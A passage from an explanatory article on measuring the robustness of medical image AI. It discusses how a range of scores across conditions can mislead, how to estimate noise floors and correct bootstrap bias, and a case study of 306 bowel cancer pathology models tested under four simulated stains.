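| As collected (reference) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Weak stain | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Strong stain | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Distinct dyes | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Similar dyes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| **Range** | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |
| **Lowest score** | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| **Largest drop from reference** | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |

Model A's range is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. Its largest drop from reference is 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06.

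### Other summaries of the same scores

A drop from reference compares a model's performance under one simulated condition with its performance on the data as collected. The range equals the largest drop only when a model does best on the reference data. This was true of the networks that Miranda Ruiz and colleagues trained in the ordinary way. Their AUC was 0.986 on the familiar scanner and stain and 0.905 on the worst of five other test sets, so the range and the largest drop were both 0.081. With a training method that penalised the network whenever a distorted image changed its output, the largest drop was 0.038. But only 65 of the 306 pathology models tested by Schoenpflug and colleagues did best on the reference data, so for the other 241 the range was larger than the largest drop.

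Worst-case performance is a model's lowest score across the tested conditions, while the range measures only the difference between its highest and lowest scores. Model C has the smallest range of the three, but Model A scores higher in its worst condition than Model C does in its best.

The range uses only two of the five scores, while the standard deviation uses all five. The standard deviation is 0.028 for Model A, 0.007 for Model B and zero for Model C. A model with an AUC of 0.92 in two conditions and 0.85 in three would have the same range as Model A but a standard deviation of 0.038, because it does badly in more conditions. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) calls some of the range's statistical properties inferior to those of other measures of variation. Factories still use the range to monitor production, because workers can easily calculate and understand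 it. It has the same advantage in a hospital, where anyone with the table can check the subtraction.

A confidence interval, unlike the robustness range, estimates how much a score might change with another sample of patients from the same source. With a standard error of 0.018, Model C's AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of about 0.765 to 0.835, even though its robustness range is zero. Testing more patients would narrow that interval but would not shrink a real difference between two stains.

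Researchers also subtract the lowest score from the highest when they compare groups of patients. Xian and colleagues define group robustness by the gap between the best- and worst-performing groups. Because those groups contain different people, a gap between patients under 50 and patients over 80 may arise because disease is harder to recognise in the older group. Differences between patients cannot explain a gap between two simulated stains, because the same patients' images are scored under both.

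### Where the range misleads

A useless model can have a range of zero, which is the best possible. For example, a program that gives every patient the same number has an AUC of 0.5 in every condition. Ranking models by range alone would put it level with Model C and ahead of Model B.

A condition that improves the score can also widen the range. If a developer raised Model A's score under strong stain from 0.92 to 0.95 and changed nothing else, the range would grow from 0.07 to 0.10, although no patient would be worse off. Strong stain was the best condition for 127 of the 306 pathology models, so part of their range is a gain. The gain is still useful to know about because it shows that the score depends on the stain, and a laboratory might decide to stain its slides more strongly. But a hospital that worries about harm needs to see the drops in score separately.

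Adding a condition can widen the range but never narrow it, because a new score either falls between the existing highest and lowest scores or replaces one of them. Two ranges are therefore comparable only if they come from the same conditions. A supplier who left "similar dyes" out of the test could report a range of 0.02 for Model A instead of 0.07 without misstating any figure.

Two models with the same range can fail in different conditions. Suppose Model D has Model A's scores in a different order, with 0.85 under weak stain and 0.90 with similar dyes. Models A and D have the same range, lowest score, largest drop and standard deviation. A laboratory whose slides tend to come out pale would have reason to avoid Model D but not Model A, and it could learn this only from the full list of scores.

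The range also covers only the conditions that testers tried. Schoenpflug and colleagues list their use of four separate stain conditions as a limitation, because effects between or beyond those points may not be linear. A model might also cope with weak stain or similar dyes alone but fail when a slide has both.

The AUC, like accuracy on reworded questions, can stay the same while results get worse for some patients and better for others.

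### How large a range chance alone produces

A model that is equally good in all five conditions will still have a measured range above zero, because each AUC comes from a limited number of patients and will vary slightly by chance. The noise floor is the average range that chance alone would produce for such a model. A measured range near or below the noise floor is not evidence that the conditions affect the model's performance.

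The calculation needs the standard error of a single AUC. For one of the best models in the pathology study, tested on 738 patients, the 95% interval ran from 0.875 to 0.944. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.069 ÷ 3.92, or about 0.018.

Assume for now that the errors in the five AUCs are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For n such values with a standard deviation of 1, *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) gives the expected range as

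multiplier = ∫ [1 − F(x)ⁿ − (1 − F(x))ⁿ] dx, over all x

F(x) is the probability that a single value falls below x. F(x)ⁿ is then the probability that all n values fall below x, and (1 − F(x))ⁿ the probability that they all fall above it. What remains in the bracket is the probability that x lies between the lowest and the highest value. Adding this up over every x gives the average distance between the two. For five values the result is 2.326, as listed in University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts*. The expected range is therefore

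2.326 × 0.018 = 0.042

However, the errors are not independent when the same patients appear in every condition. If a test set happens to contain many difficult patients, all five AUCs will be too low, and subtracting one from another removes most of that error. To see how much, we can split the error in condition k into a part that all conditions share and a part of its own:

error in condition k = σ × (√ρ × Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × Zₖ)

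Here σ is the standard error, ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two conditions, and Z₀ and Zₖ are independent normal values with a standard deviation of 1. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) describes this way of splitting equally correlated normal values as well known. Z₀ is the same in all five conditions, so it disappears when we subtract the lowest AUC from the highest. Only the second part remains:

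expected range = 2.326 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.95, √(1 − ρ) is 0.224 and the expected range falls to about 0.009. The table shows how the noise floor grows with the number of conditions when the standard error stays at 0.018.

| Conditions | Multiplier | Noise floor, independent errors | Noise floor, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 2.326 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
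| 10 | 3.078 | 0.055 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 3.735 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

A tester who tries 20 conditions should thus expect a larger range than one who tries five, even if no condition has any effect.

The noise floor is an average, so chance will often produce a somewhat larger range. Factories usually investigate when a range is more than three of its own standard deviations above the expected value. In the York table, this limit for five values is 4.918 times the standard deviation of a single value. With shared patients, the limit is 4.918 × 0.018 × 0.224, or about 0.020. Model B's range of 0.02 is at this limit, and Model A's 0.07 is far above it. If testers had used different patients in each condition, the limit would have been 0.089, and even Model A's range could have been due to chance.

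The correlation of 0.95 is an assumption, and the noise floor depends heavily on it. For five conditions, the floor would be 0.019 at a correlation of 0.80 and 0.004 at 0.99. Testers can estimate σ√(1 − ρ) from their own data with a paired bootstrap. In each resample, they calculate the AUC for two conditions on the same patients and record the difference. Dividing the standard deviation of these differences by √2 gives the estimate. The noise floor for five conditions is therefore about 1.645 times the standard deviation of the differences.

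Some pairs of conditions will correlate more closely than others, because a slight change of stain barely reorders the patients while a drastic one may reorder many of them. The formula is therefore an approximation, but it is good enough to stop people from ranking models by tiny differences. The steadiest pathology models had ranges of about 0.007, which chance alone could easily produce at a correlation of 0.95. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so four times as many patients would halve the noise floor.

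### Why a bootstrapped range is too large

A measured range tends to exceed the true one. If the true range is zero, for example, the measured range can be too large but never too small. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for differences between groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and compared six common summaries of the differences between groups with the true values. All six, including the highest score minus the lowest, overstated the differences, and the error grew as people were split into more, smaller groups.

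Bootstrapping the range makes the error worse. The measured AUCs scatter around the true ones, and the AUCs in each bootstrap sample scatter again around the measured ones. The two layers of noise have about the same variance, so their combined standard deviation is about √2 times that of one layer. For five equally good conditions with the figures above, the average bootstrapped range would be about 0.013, compared with a noise floor of 0.009 and a true range of zero.

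The usual 95% bootstrap interval has the same fault. No bootstrapped range can be negative and hardly any is exactly zero, so the interval will almost always exclude zero even when the conditions have no effect. Lum and colleagues showed this problem for the variance between groups by simulating 100 groups of 50 people for whom a model was equally accurate, and repeating the simulation 1,000 times. None of the 1,000 ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true variance of zero. After they corrected for both layers of noise, 99.7% of the intervals did. In real census data, the ordinary intervals had indicated that a model's sensitivity differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals were compatible with no difference.

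*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to estimate the value of the best option in an experiment, gives the mathematical reason. The standard bootstrap works for a maximum when the true averages differ, but fails when they are equal. A range combines a maximum with a minimum, so it has the same weakness, and its bootstrap interval is least reliable for the steadiest models. Schoenpflug and colleagues bootstrapped their ranges with 1,000 resamples. Their intervals for steady models are probably too high, which would make the gap between steady and unsteady models look smaller than it is.

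A better report begins with the score in every condition and its difference from the reference score, each with an interval from a paired bootstrap. The difference between two conditions chosen beforehand can be positive or negative, so noise does not push it in one direction. With four simulated conditions, testers can use 98.75% intervals for the differences instead of 95% ones, which keeps the chance that any of the four wrongly excludes zero to about 5% at most. Without a correction like this, picking out the largest drop afterwards would make it more likely that noise is mistaken for a real drop.

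A report can give the measured range and the noise floor alongside these figures. Subtracting the noise floor from the range would often correct too much. Model A's score for "similar dyes" is so far below the others that chance had little to do with its being the lowest. The remaining bias comes mainly from picking the highest of the other four scores, which are similar, and is smaller than the noise floor for five equal scores.

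Readers who want one corrected number can use the standard deviation, because its bias has a simple formula. Lum and colleagues subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the scores, and set the result to zero if it is negative. Their groups contain different people, so their errors are independent. With the same patients in every condition, testers should subtract only the part of the noise that the conditions do not share:

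corrected variance = variance of the scores − σ² × (1 − ρ)

Model B's five scores have a variance of 0.000050. Subtracting 0.000016 for noise leaves 0.000034, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.007 to 0.006. The formula for independent groups would have subtracted 0.000324, more than the entire variance, and wrongly made Model B appear perfectly steady. It would also have reduced Model A's standard deviation from 0.028 to 0.021, when the right figure is 0.027. If testers bootstrap the corrected variance, they must subtract roughly twice as much noise in each resample, because resampling adds a second layer of noise.

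### What an AUC range leaves out

Even a range with no statistical error would not show a uniform shift in scores, such as the 20 points the imaginary scanner added for every patient.

To see how much an AUC range can hide, suppose Model B's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. The threshold gives equal sensitivity and specificity on the slides as collected. One condition then lowers every patient's score by half a standard deviation, and another raises every score by the same amount.

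| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All scores lower | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| All scores higher | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| **Range** | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Of 100 patients with the disease, the model misses 20 on the slides as collected and 37 when the scores are lower. The AUC does not change, so its range is zero.

Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, found this pattern in trained networks. They changed the contrast, brightness, brightness curve, sharpness or blur of chest X-rays and skin photographs, at six strengths each, and tested four network designs. In most cases the AUC hardly moved, but at a fixed threshold the true positive rate (sensitivity) and the false positive rate (one minus specificity) shifted by amounts that depended on the design and the diagnosis. For fluid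 around the lungs, two of the designs, DenseNet and the Vision Transformer, had nearly the same AUC on the unaltered X-rays, between 0.86 and 0.88 in every sex and race group. But the Vision Transformer's true and false positive rates were much steadier when the images changed. It lost much of this advantage when the researchers trained it from scratch rather than from a network already trained on everyday photographs.

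These networks are older than today's foundation models, and generic image changes are an imperfect guide to real equipment, but real scanners can have the same effect. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, chose a threshold for a breast cancer model that made sensitivity equal to specificity on images from one scanner, then applied the same threshold to images from three others. The AUC carried over well, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially on all three.

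The researchers also calculated Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On one new scanner, it rose from 0.295 to 0.651 after they adjusted the model's scores to have the same distribution as on the original scanner. On another, the adjustment restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity, but the index barely changed, from 0.599 to 0.594. Any summary that adds sensitivity and specificity can hide a shift between them, because a loss in one cancels a gain in the other. Testers should therefore give a separate range for each.

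The women in that study differed from scanner to scanner, so the scanners may not explain everything. But Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update that sharpened the images from a single scanner, and the balance again changed suddenly. The practical effect can be very large. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British screening programme where the supplier's preset threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women, which local adjustment reduced to 13.0%. A new version of the AI model can have a similar effect to a new scanner. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, an update to software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61, and specificity at the old threshold fell from 45.8% to 23.1%.

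Ranges for sensitivity and specificity depend on the chosen threshold, so testers have to state it and keep it the same in every condition. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* recommends choosing thresholds on the development data and leaving them unchanged in outside tests. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* reports results at several thresholds for biopsies from three collections. The AUC range across the collections was 0.042.

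| Threshold | Range of sensitivity | Range of specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.036 | 0.124 |
| 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.078 |

A reader who saw only the AUC or the sensitivity would have missed the much larger change in specificity at the higher threshold. The three sets contain different patients, and one has only 65 biopsies without cancer, so some of the variation is noise. If the errors are independent, the noise floor for specificity at that threshold is about 0.056, less than half the range of 0.124.

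Sensitivity and specificity need separate noise floors because each is calculated from only some of the patients. With 100 patients who have the disease and a sensitivity of 0.80, the standard error is 0.04, more than twice the 0.018 assumed for the AUC. The noise floor for five conditions would be 0.093 if the errors were independent and 0.021 if they had a correlation of 0.95.

The AUC has a further drawback when testers compare the ranges of different models, because an equal fall of 0.02 in two models' AUCs need not do patients equal harm. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that the AUC is a kind of accuracy averaged over many possible disease frequencies, with the model's own scores determining how much each frequency counts. Two models' AUCs therefore weight those frequencies differently. The AUC also does not account for how much worse it is to miss a cancer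 than to raise a false alarm.

Calibration also needs its own figures. A simple measure is the number of patients who have the disease divided by the sum of the model's probabilities. This ratio should be 1. If 100 patients have the disease and the probabilities add up to 80 under weak stain and 125 under strong stain, the ratios are 1.25 and 0.80, a range of 0.45. Testers should show the ratio for every condition, because a model with a ratio of 1.25 throughout has a range of zero even though it understates the risk. Van Calster and colleagues recommend judging medical models mainly on how well they separate patients, on calibration and on whether they lead to better decisions. They warn that comparing the calibration of two models often takes more data. The published pathology ranges do not yet cover calibration, which Schoenpflug and colleagues list as future work along with the stability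 of the scores themselves.

For models that measure something, such as the width of a lung nodule, testers also need a range for the measurement. Soliman argues for reporting measurement errors and missed nodules separately instead of combining them in one score.

Together, the AUC range and the ranges at a fixed threshold can help a hospital decide how to respond to a change. If sensitivity falls sharply but the AUC holds steady, a new threshold can probably restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity. In the mammography study, images from as few as 250 women on the new scanner were enough to correct the scores, and the women's diagnoses were not needed. If the AUC falls, the model has become worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones, and a new threshold cannot fix that.

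## A worked case: 306 pathology models under four simulated stains

Schoenpflug and colleagues calculated the robustness range for 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours, in images of bowel cancer. They ran every model on slides from the same 738 patients, once as collected and once under each of four simulated stains. They took the strength and colour of these stains from measurements of real slides. Testing so many models let them show how much models with similar scores can differ in robustness.

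### A genetic feature in an ordinary slide

Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a short sequence repeats many times. Cells easily miscopy them, and mismatch repair proteins normally correct the mistakes. If a tumour loses one of these proteins, the mistakes build up and its microsatellites become unstable. Schau, Nagpal and colleagues note in *H&E-Based MSI Predictor Generalizes to External Site Stain and Scanner Characteristics* (2023) that this instability is associated with response to immunotherapy in several types of cancer.

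Laboratories usually detect instability by analysing the tumour's DNA or checking whether the repair proteins are present. TIAToolbox's *Prediction of Molecular Pathways and Key Mutations* points out that a prediction from an ordinary stained slide could save time and money by making these tests unnecessary.

On an ordinary slide, hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the surrounding tissue pink. The strength and colour of both dyes vary between laboratories. A pathologist can allow for a pale slide, but a model receives only pixel values, so it may respond to a change in the dye as if the tissue had changed.

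### Separating the two dyes

To simulate another stain, software has to estimate how much of each dye is in every pixel. It starts from the Beer-Lambert law, which relates the amount of an absorbing substance to the light that passes through it:

optical density = −ln(I ÷ I₀)

I is the brightness of the pixel and I₀ is the brightness of clear glass, typically 255. Optical density is proportional to the amount of dye, but brightness is not. A pixel with a brightness of 128 has an optical density of 0.69. Doubling the dye raises the optical density to 1.38 and lowers the brightness to about 64. The same doubling lowers a paler pixel only from 200 to 157. An ordinary brightness control set to halve the first pixel's brightness would also halve the second's, to 100, so it cannot imitate a stronger stain.

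In a colour image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness, and therefore three optical densities. Each dye absorbs the three colours in fixed proportions, which form its stain vector. Hematoxylin absorbs relatively more red light, and eosin relatively more green. Schoenpflug and colleagues treat each pixel as a sum:

optical densities ≈ hematoxylin amount × hematoxylin vector + eosin amount × eosin vector + residual

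The angle between the two stain vectors measures how different the dye colours are. A small angle means that they look alike.

An invented example with only red and green shows how the separation works. Suppose one unit of hematoxylin adds 0.8 to the red optical density and 0.6 to the green, while one unit of eosin adds 0.6 to the red and 0.8 to the green. The angle between these two stain vectors is about 16°. A pixel with optical densities of 1.1 in red and 1.0 in green must contain one unit of hematoxylin and half a unit of eosin, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0.

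Once the software has the amounts, it can change either the amounts or the vectors and calculate new pixel values. The table shows the effect on two pixels that each contain one unit of a single dye.

| | Hematoxylin pixel (red, green) | Eosin pixel (red, green) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 115, 140 | 140, 115 |
| Twice as much dye | 51, 77 | 77, 51 |
| Dye colours only 5° apart | 122, 130 | 130, 122 |

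More dye darkens both pixels but leaves them easy to tell apart. Moving the dye colours closer together keeps the pixels about as bright but shrinks the difference between them from 25 to 8.

On a real slide, the software also has to find the stain vectors. It collects the optical densities of many pixels, which mostly lie near a plane because they come from mixtures of two dyes. It finds this plane with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a cloud of points, and then identifies each dye's direction within the plane.

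The residual is the colour that the two dyes do not account for, such as the colour of blood. In pixels where it exceeds 0.1, Schoenpflug and colleagues multiply it by 0.01, because it would otherwise produce unrealistic colours after the change of stain. They acknowledge that blood, dead tissue and heavily pigmented areas may still not look fully realistic.

### Choosing the four stains

The simulated stains come from PLISM, a public collection described in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*. PLISM's makers put 46 human tissues on each slide, stained the same or neighbouring sections in different ways, and recorded them with slide scanners and smartphones. They then aligned the images patch by patch, so a colour difference between matching patches probably comes from the stain or the device.

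Schoenpflug and colleagues used only the images from the seven slide scanners. They left out two of the 13 staining conditions because soaking the tissue in hematoxylin overnight had made it unrealistically dark. The remaining 11 stains and seven scanners gave 77 combinations, each with 3,417 patches. For each combination, they measured the two stain vectors and the strength of each dye and stored the results in a reference library. They defined strength as the 95th percentile of the amount of dye across pixels, which reflects well-stained tissue without giving weight to extremes such as blood.

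They chose the combinations with the weakest and strongest stains, and two with common types of hematoxylin. Harris hematoxylin gave the most distinct dye colours, and Gill hematoxylin the most similar.

| Simulated condition | Value in the reference library | Values in the test slides as collected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stain | hematoxylin 0.68, eosin 0.63 | hematoxylin 0.57–3.10, eosin 0.46–2.20 |
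| Strong stain | hematoxylin 3.22, eosin 2.02 | the same |
| Distinct dyes | angle of 15.9° | 5.1°–23.6° |
| Similar dyes | angle of 5.0° | the same |

The last column is evidence that the conditions are realistic, since individual slides in the test set already come close to each of these values or go beyond them. The simulation extends this to a laboratory where every slide looks that way.

To measure the test slides, the researchers sampled ten small areas from each one and took the median. They also compared samples of ten areas with a larger pool of 50, and found that ten gave stable estimates. The software then scales each slide to the chosen strength:

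new amount of dye = old amount × (target strength ÷ the slide's own strength)

For a slide with a hematoxylin strength of 1.5, the strong-stain condition multiplies the hematoxylin in every pixel by 3.22 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.1. Two of the four conditions change only the strength of a slide's stain, and the other two change only its dye colours.

In real laboratories, dye colour and stain strength tend to change together. The PLISM stains designed to have distinct colours were also weaker, with a median hematoxylin strength of 1.58 compared with 2.10 for the others. So a laboratory with similar dye colours may also have a strong stain, and none of the four conditions covers that combination.

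The library also gives a rough idea of where stain differences come from. Dye colours varied more between staining methods (a standard deviation of 3.7° in the angle) than between scanners (1.9°). Strength varied slightly more between scanners, at 0.56 compared with 0.47 for hematoxylin and 0.28 compared with 0.25 for eosin. The March 2026 preprint swapped the labels for staining methods and scanners, and its figures contradicted its statement that scanners affected eosin strength more than stains did. The August 2026 journal version corrects this, which reverses the practical lesson. A laboratory that wants to change its dye colours should look at its staining method before its scanner.

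### Building 300 models and borrowing six

A tissue slide is too large for most networks to process at once, so the software cuts the tissue into squares, here about 0.22 mm wide. A pathology foundation model turns each square into a list of numbers. A much smaller network then gives each square a weight, adds up the weighted lists and calculates one score for the patient. This approach, called attention-based multiple instance learning, is popular because researchers can leave the foundation model as it is and train only the small network, which takes little compute.

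Schoenpflug and colleagues trained 100 of these small networks on each of three foundation models, UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2. The training data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, and included 600 slides from 591 patients. To imitate the variety of models a hospital might receive, they varied the random seed, one training setting and the division of patients between training and validation. They also left out up to ten of the contributing institutions at random, but always kept at least 90% of the data.

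The six public models came from two other research groups. Wagner and colleagues had trained one on more than 13,000 patients from 16 collections, using an older foundation model, CTransPath. Niehues and colleagues had trained five versions of one design on different parts of their data, using another foundation model, RetCCL.

The researchers tested the models on SurGen, a public collection of bowel cancer slides from 843 patients. They excluded 92 patients whose only slides showed cancer that had spread outside the bowel, 11 with no result for microsatellite instability and two with too little tissue. That left 738 patients, with one slide each. None of the 300 new models had trained on data from these patients.

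Training and testing took 444 hours on graphics processors. The researchers converted the slides into numbers once for each foundation model and condition, then reused those numbers for every small network built on that model. Testing another hundred such networks would therefore add little work.

### Scores, ranges and the effect of each stain

On the slides as collected, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. Their robustness ranges varied from 0.007 to 0.079. Two models reached an AUC of 0.920 with strong stain, so 0.911 can be the maximum only for the slides as collected, although the paper's abstract gives 0.769 to 0.911 as the range across all models and staining conditions.

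Models with a higher AUC tended to have a slightly smaller range, meaning they were steadier. The correlation between AUC and range was −0.28, with an interval of −0.39 to −0.17, so differences in AUC account for only about 8% of the variation in range (the correlation squared). The preprint gave the correlation as −0.22 in its abstract but −0.28 in its results section. The journal version gives −0.28 in both.

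The correlation also depended on the foundation model. It was −0.51 among models built on UNI2-h, −0.36 among those built on Virchow2, and −0.14 among those built on H-Optimus-1, though this last correlation could be due to chance.

The next table shows how each stain changed the AUC across all 306 models.

| Condition | Models that did best in it | Median change in AUC | Largest fall in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
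| As collected | 65 | – | – |
| Weak stain | 30 | −0.005 | 0.045 |
| Strong stain | 127 | +0.001 | 0.044 |
| Distinct dyes | 51 | −0.001 | 0.032 |
| Similar dyes | 33 | −0.006 | 0.078 |

No stain made much difference to a typical model, but each lowered the AUC of at least one model by more than 0.03. Even strong stain did so, although it was the best condition for more models than any other. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that a stain is safe because it suits most models.

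Similar dyes caused the largest single fall. In the invented example, they also reduced the contrast between nuclei and their surroundings, which would explain why some models performed worse. The model that lost 0.078 must have a range of 0.078 or 0.079, the two largest possible in this study, so the loss accounts for all or almost all of its range.

The researchers were surprised that Virchow2 was less robust to stain than UNI2-h and H-Optimus-1. In the tests by de Jong and colleagues, it had been the only foundation model in which an image's neighbours more often shared its cancer type than its hospital. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), which introduced PathoROB, had also ranked it higher. The results need not conflict, because those tests measured every trace of a hospital in the foundation model's numerical output, while this one changed only the stain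 and measured the final prediction, which may depend very little on those traces.

Wagner and colleagues' model is further evidence of this. It had the highest AUC on the slides as collected, 0.911, and a fairly small range of 0.021, although earlier tests had found its foundation model less robust. Schoenpflug and colleagues suggest that training the second network well can make up for a sensitive foundation model. The much larger and more varied training set is a likely reason for the result, but this one model also has a different design, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of data and design.

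### Ten models with high scores and small ranges

Schoenpflug and colleagues then looked for models with an AUC above 0.90 on the slides as collected and a range below 0.03. Ten models met both requirements.

| Foundation model | Number of models | AUC as collected | Robustness range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 7 | 0.902–0.911 | 0.009–0.013 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 2 | 0.902–0.905 | 0.020–0.024 |
| CTransPath (Wagner and colleagues) | 1 | 0.911 | 0.021 |

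The AUCs barely differ, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The interval is 0.875 to 0.944 for the best UNI2-h model and 0.865 to 0.941 for the best H-Optimus-1 model. The performance ranges fall into two clearer groups, and the researchers conclude that range helps to distinguish models that AUC cannot.

Their figures support a weaker version of this. The ten AUCs differ by at most 0.009, about an eighth of the width of a typical AUC interval. The middle of the UNI2-h ranges is about 0.011 below the middle of the H-Optimus-1 ranges, and the intervals for these ranges are typically 0.019 wide for UNI2-h and 0.031 wide for H-Optimus-1. This gap is nearly half the width of an interval, a clearer separation than for AUC, but the intervals still overlap. Because a range cannot be negative, the upper end of an interval 0.019 wide must be at least 0.019, and the wider H-Optimus-1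 intervals must extend well below the measured 0.020 to 0.024.

The same widths show how close the small ranges are to the noise floor, the range that chance alone would produce. An interval width of 0.019 implies a standard error of about 0.005 for the range. The noise floor for five conditions is therefore between about 0.008 and 0.013, depending on how far apart the highest and lowest scores are. The seven UNI2-h models have ranges of 0.009 to 0.013, so with 738 patients the study cannot show that stain affects these models or rank them by steadiness. For the H-Optimus-1 models, the same calculation gives a noise floor between 0.013 and 0.021, so even their ranges are not far above chance. This is a rough estimate from published intervals, and the researchers could calculate an exact one from the patients' scores.

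A buyer also needs the score in every condition, because the range alone doesn't show whether a model improved or got worse. The two H-Optimus-1 models in the table have almost the same range, but most of it is a gain for one and a loss for the other. One model's AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.920 with strong stain. Since its range is at most 0.024, its AUC cannot have fallen by more than about 0.008 in any condition. The largest fall among the ten models, 0.019 with similar dyes, must belong to the other H-Optimus-1 model, because the UNI2-h ranges are too small and Wagner and colleagues' model lost only about 0.012.

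As a group, the ten models seem to respond to stain more consistently than the rest. Eight did best with strong stain and two with distinct dyes. The median change was +0.005 with strong stain and −0.005 with weak stain, and no model lost more than 0.004 with strong stain or 0.002 with distinct dyes.

However, the researchers chose these models and described their performance using the same 738 patients. The best results in any test are usually partly due to luck, so these models would probably have slightly lower AUCs and slightly larger ranges in new patients. The falls are also small partly because the researchers selected models with ranges below 0.03, so none could have lost more than that. Seven of the ten share a foundation model and nearly all their training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between seven unrelated products.

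Choosing the models on half of the patients and reporting their results on the other half would remove this bias. It would also make each AUC about 1.4 times less precise, which is a serious drawback when the differences are already small.

### When every slide has the same stain

Schoenpflug and colleagues do not discuss another problem with the four simulated conditions. In a real laboratory, some slides come out darker than others, but in the strong stain condition every slide has the same stain strength. The simulation therefore changes the average strength and also removes the variation between slides.

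The second change can affect the AUC on its own. Suppose a model gives darker slides slightly higher scores. A dark slide from a patient with a stable tumour may score higher than a pale slide from a patient with an unstable one. Giving every slide the same stain strength removes this error, whichever strength the testers choose. Some of the 127 models that did best with strong stain may therefore have improved because the stain was even, not because it was strong. A laboratory that switched to a stronger stain would still have uneven slides, so it might not see the same gain.

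The conditions also move some slides in the wrong direction. The palest test slide has a hematoxylin strength of 0.57, and "weak stain" darkens it by raising that to 0.68. Likewise, "distinct dyes" brings the colours closer together on any slide where they are more than 15.9° apart. The researchers note that the test slides often go beyond the library's range of angles.

Testers could separate the two changes by multiplying the dye in every slide by the same factor, which would make all the slides darker but keep the differences between them. Alternatively, they could add a condition that gives every slide the test set's average strength. Any change in AUC in that condition would be due to evenness.

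Separating the dyes in a slide image and recombining them may also affect a model's results, even if the stain stays the same. The software reduces residual colour, and errors in the estimated stain vectors can alter the image. Rebuilding every slide with its own stain values and rerunning the models would control for this. The paper's main text describes no such control, so part of any fall in AUC could come from the rebuilding.

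Another study supports the concern. *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* tested models on slides from 289 patients in Erlangen, Germany, with and without stain normalisation, which gives all slides a common stain and is meant to help the models. The study used Macenko and colleagues' method, on which Schoenpflug and colleagues also based their separation of the dyes. Normalisation lowered the average AUC from 0.761 to 0.688 for models built on the foundation model UNI, and from 0.753 to 0.701 for those built on CTransPath. The fall for the UNI models is nearly as large as the worst one among the 306 bowel cancer models.

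The bowel cancer results suggest that rebuilding did less harm there. If it had badly damaged the images, the typical model would have lost accuracy in all four conditions, but the median changes with strong stain and distinct dyes were close to zero. Rebuilding may still have lowered the AUC while more even staining raised it by a similar amount. Because all 306 models received the same rebuilt slides, these doubts matter less for comparing models than for predicting what would happen if a laboratory changed its own stain.

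### Staining and scanning real slides again

The alternative to simulation is to stain or scan the same tissue again. This captures factors that Schoenpflug and colleagues left out, such as slice thickness, scanner focus and image compression.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes an unusually thorough example. The researchers took one case of each of 14 soft tissue tumours or conditions that resemble them, and cut 30 neighbouring slices from each. They sent one slice from every case to each of 30 British hospital laboratories, which stained it in their usual way. They then scanned the returned slides on three scanners, producing 1,243 images. For another set, they stained eight cases of each type in one laboratory and scanned every slide on all three scanners, so that only the scanner varied.

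This design includes 30 real stains, rather than the simulation's four artificial ones, but only 14 tumours. Each of the 30 laboratories has to stain a slide from every tumour, so each added patient requires 30 more stained slides. A simulation can include hundreds of patients with little extra work.

The study also tested seven models on a more ordinary collection of 813 slides from 74 institutions. The models had been trained on slides from one hospital. The table shows their average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses.

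| Model | New slides from the training hospital | Slides from 74 institutions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 0.921 | 0.859 | 0.062 |
| TITAN | 0.932 | 0.869 | 0.063 |
| PRISM | 0.882 | 0.811 | 0.071 |
| UNI-v2 | 0.939 | 0.842 | 0.097 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 0.911 | 0.737 | 0.174 |
| Google Path Foundation | 0.911 | 0.736 | 0.175 |
| ResNet50 | 0.821 | 0.466 | 0.355 |

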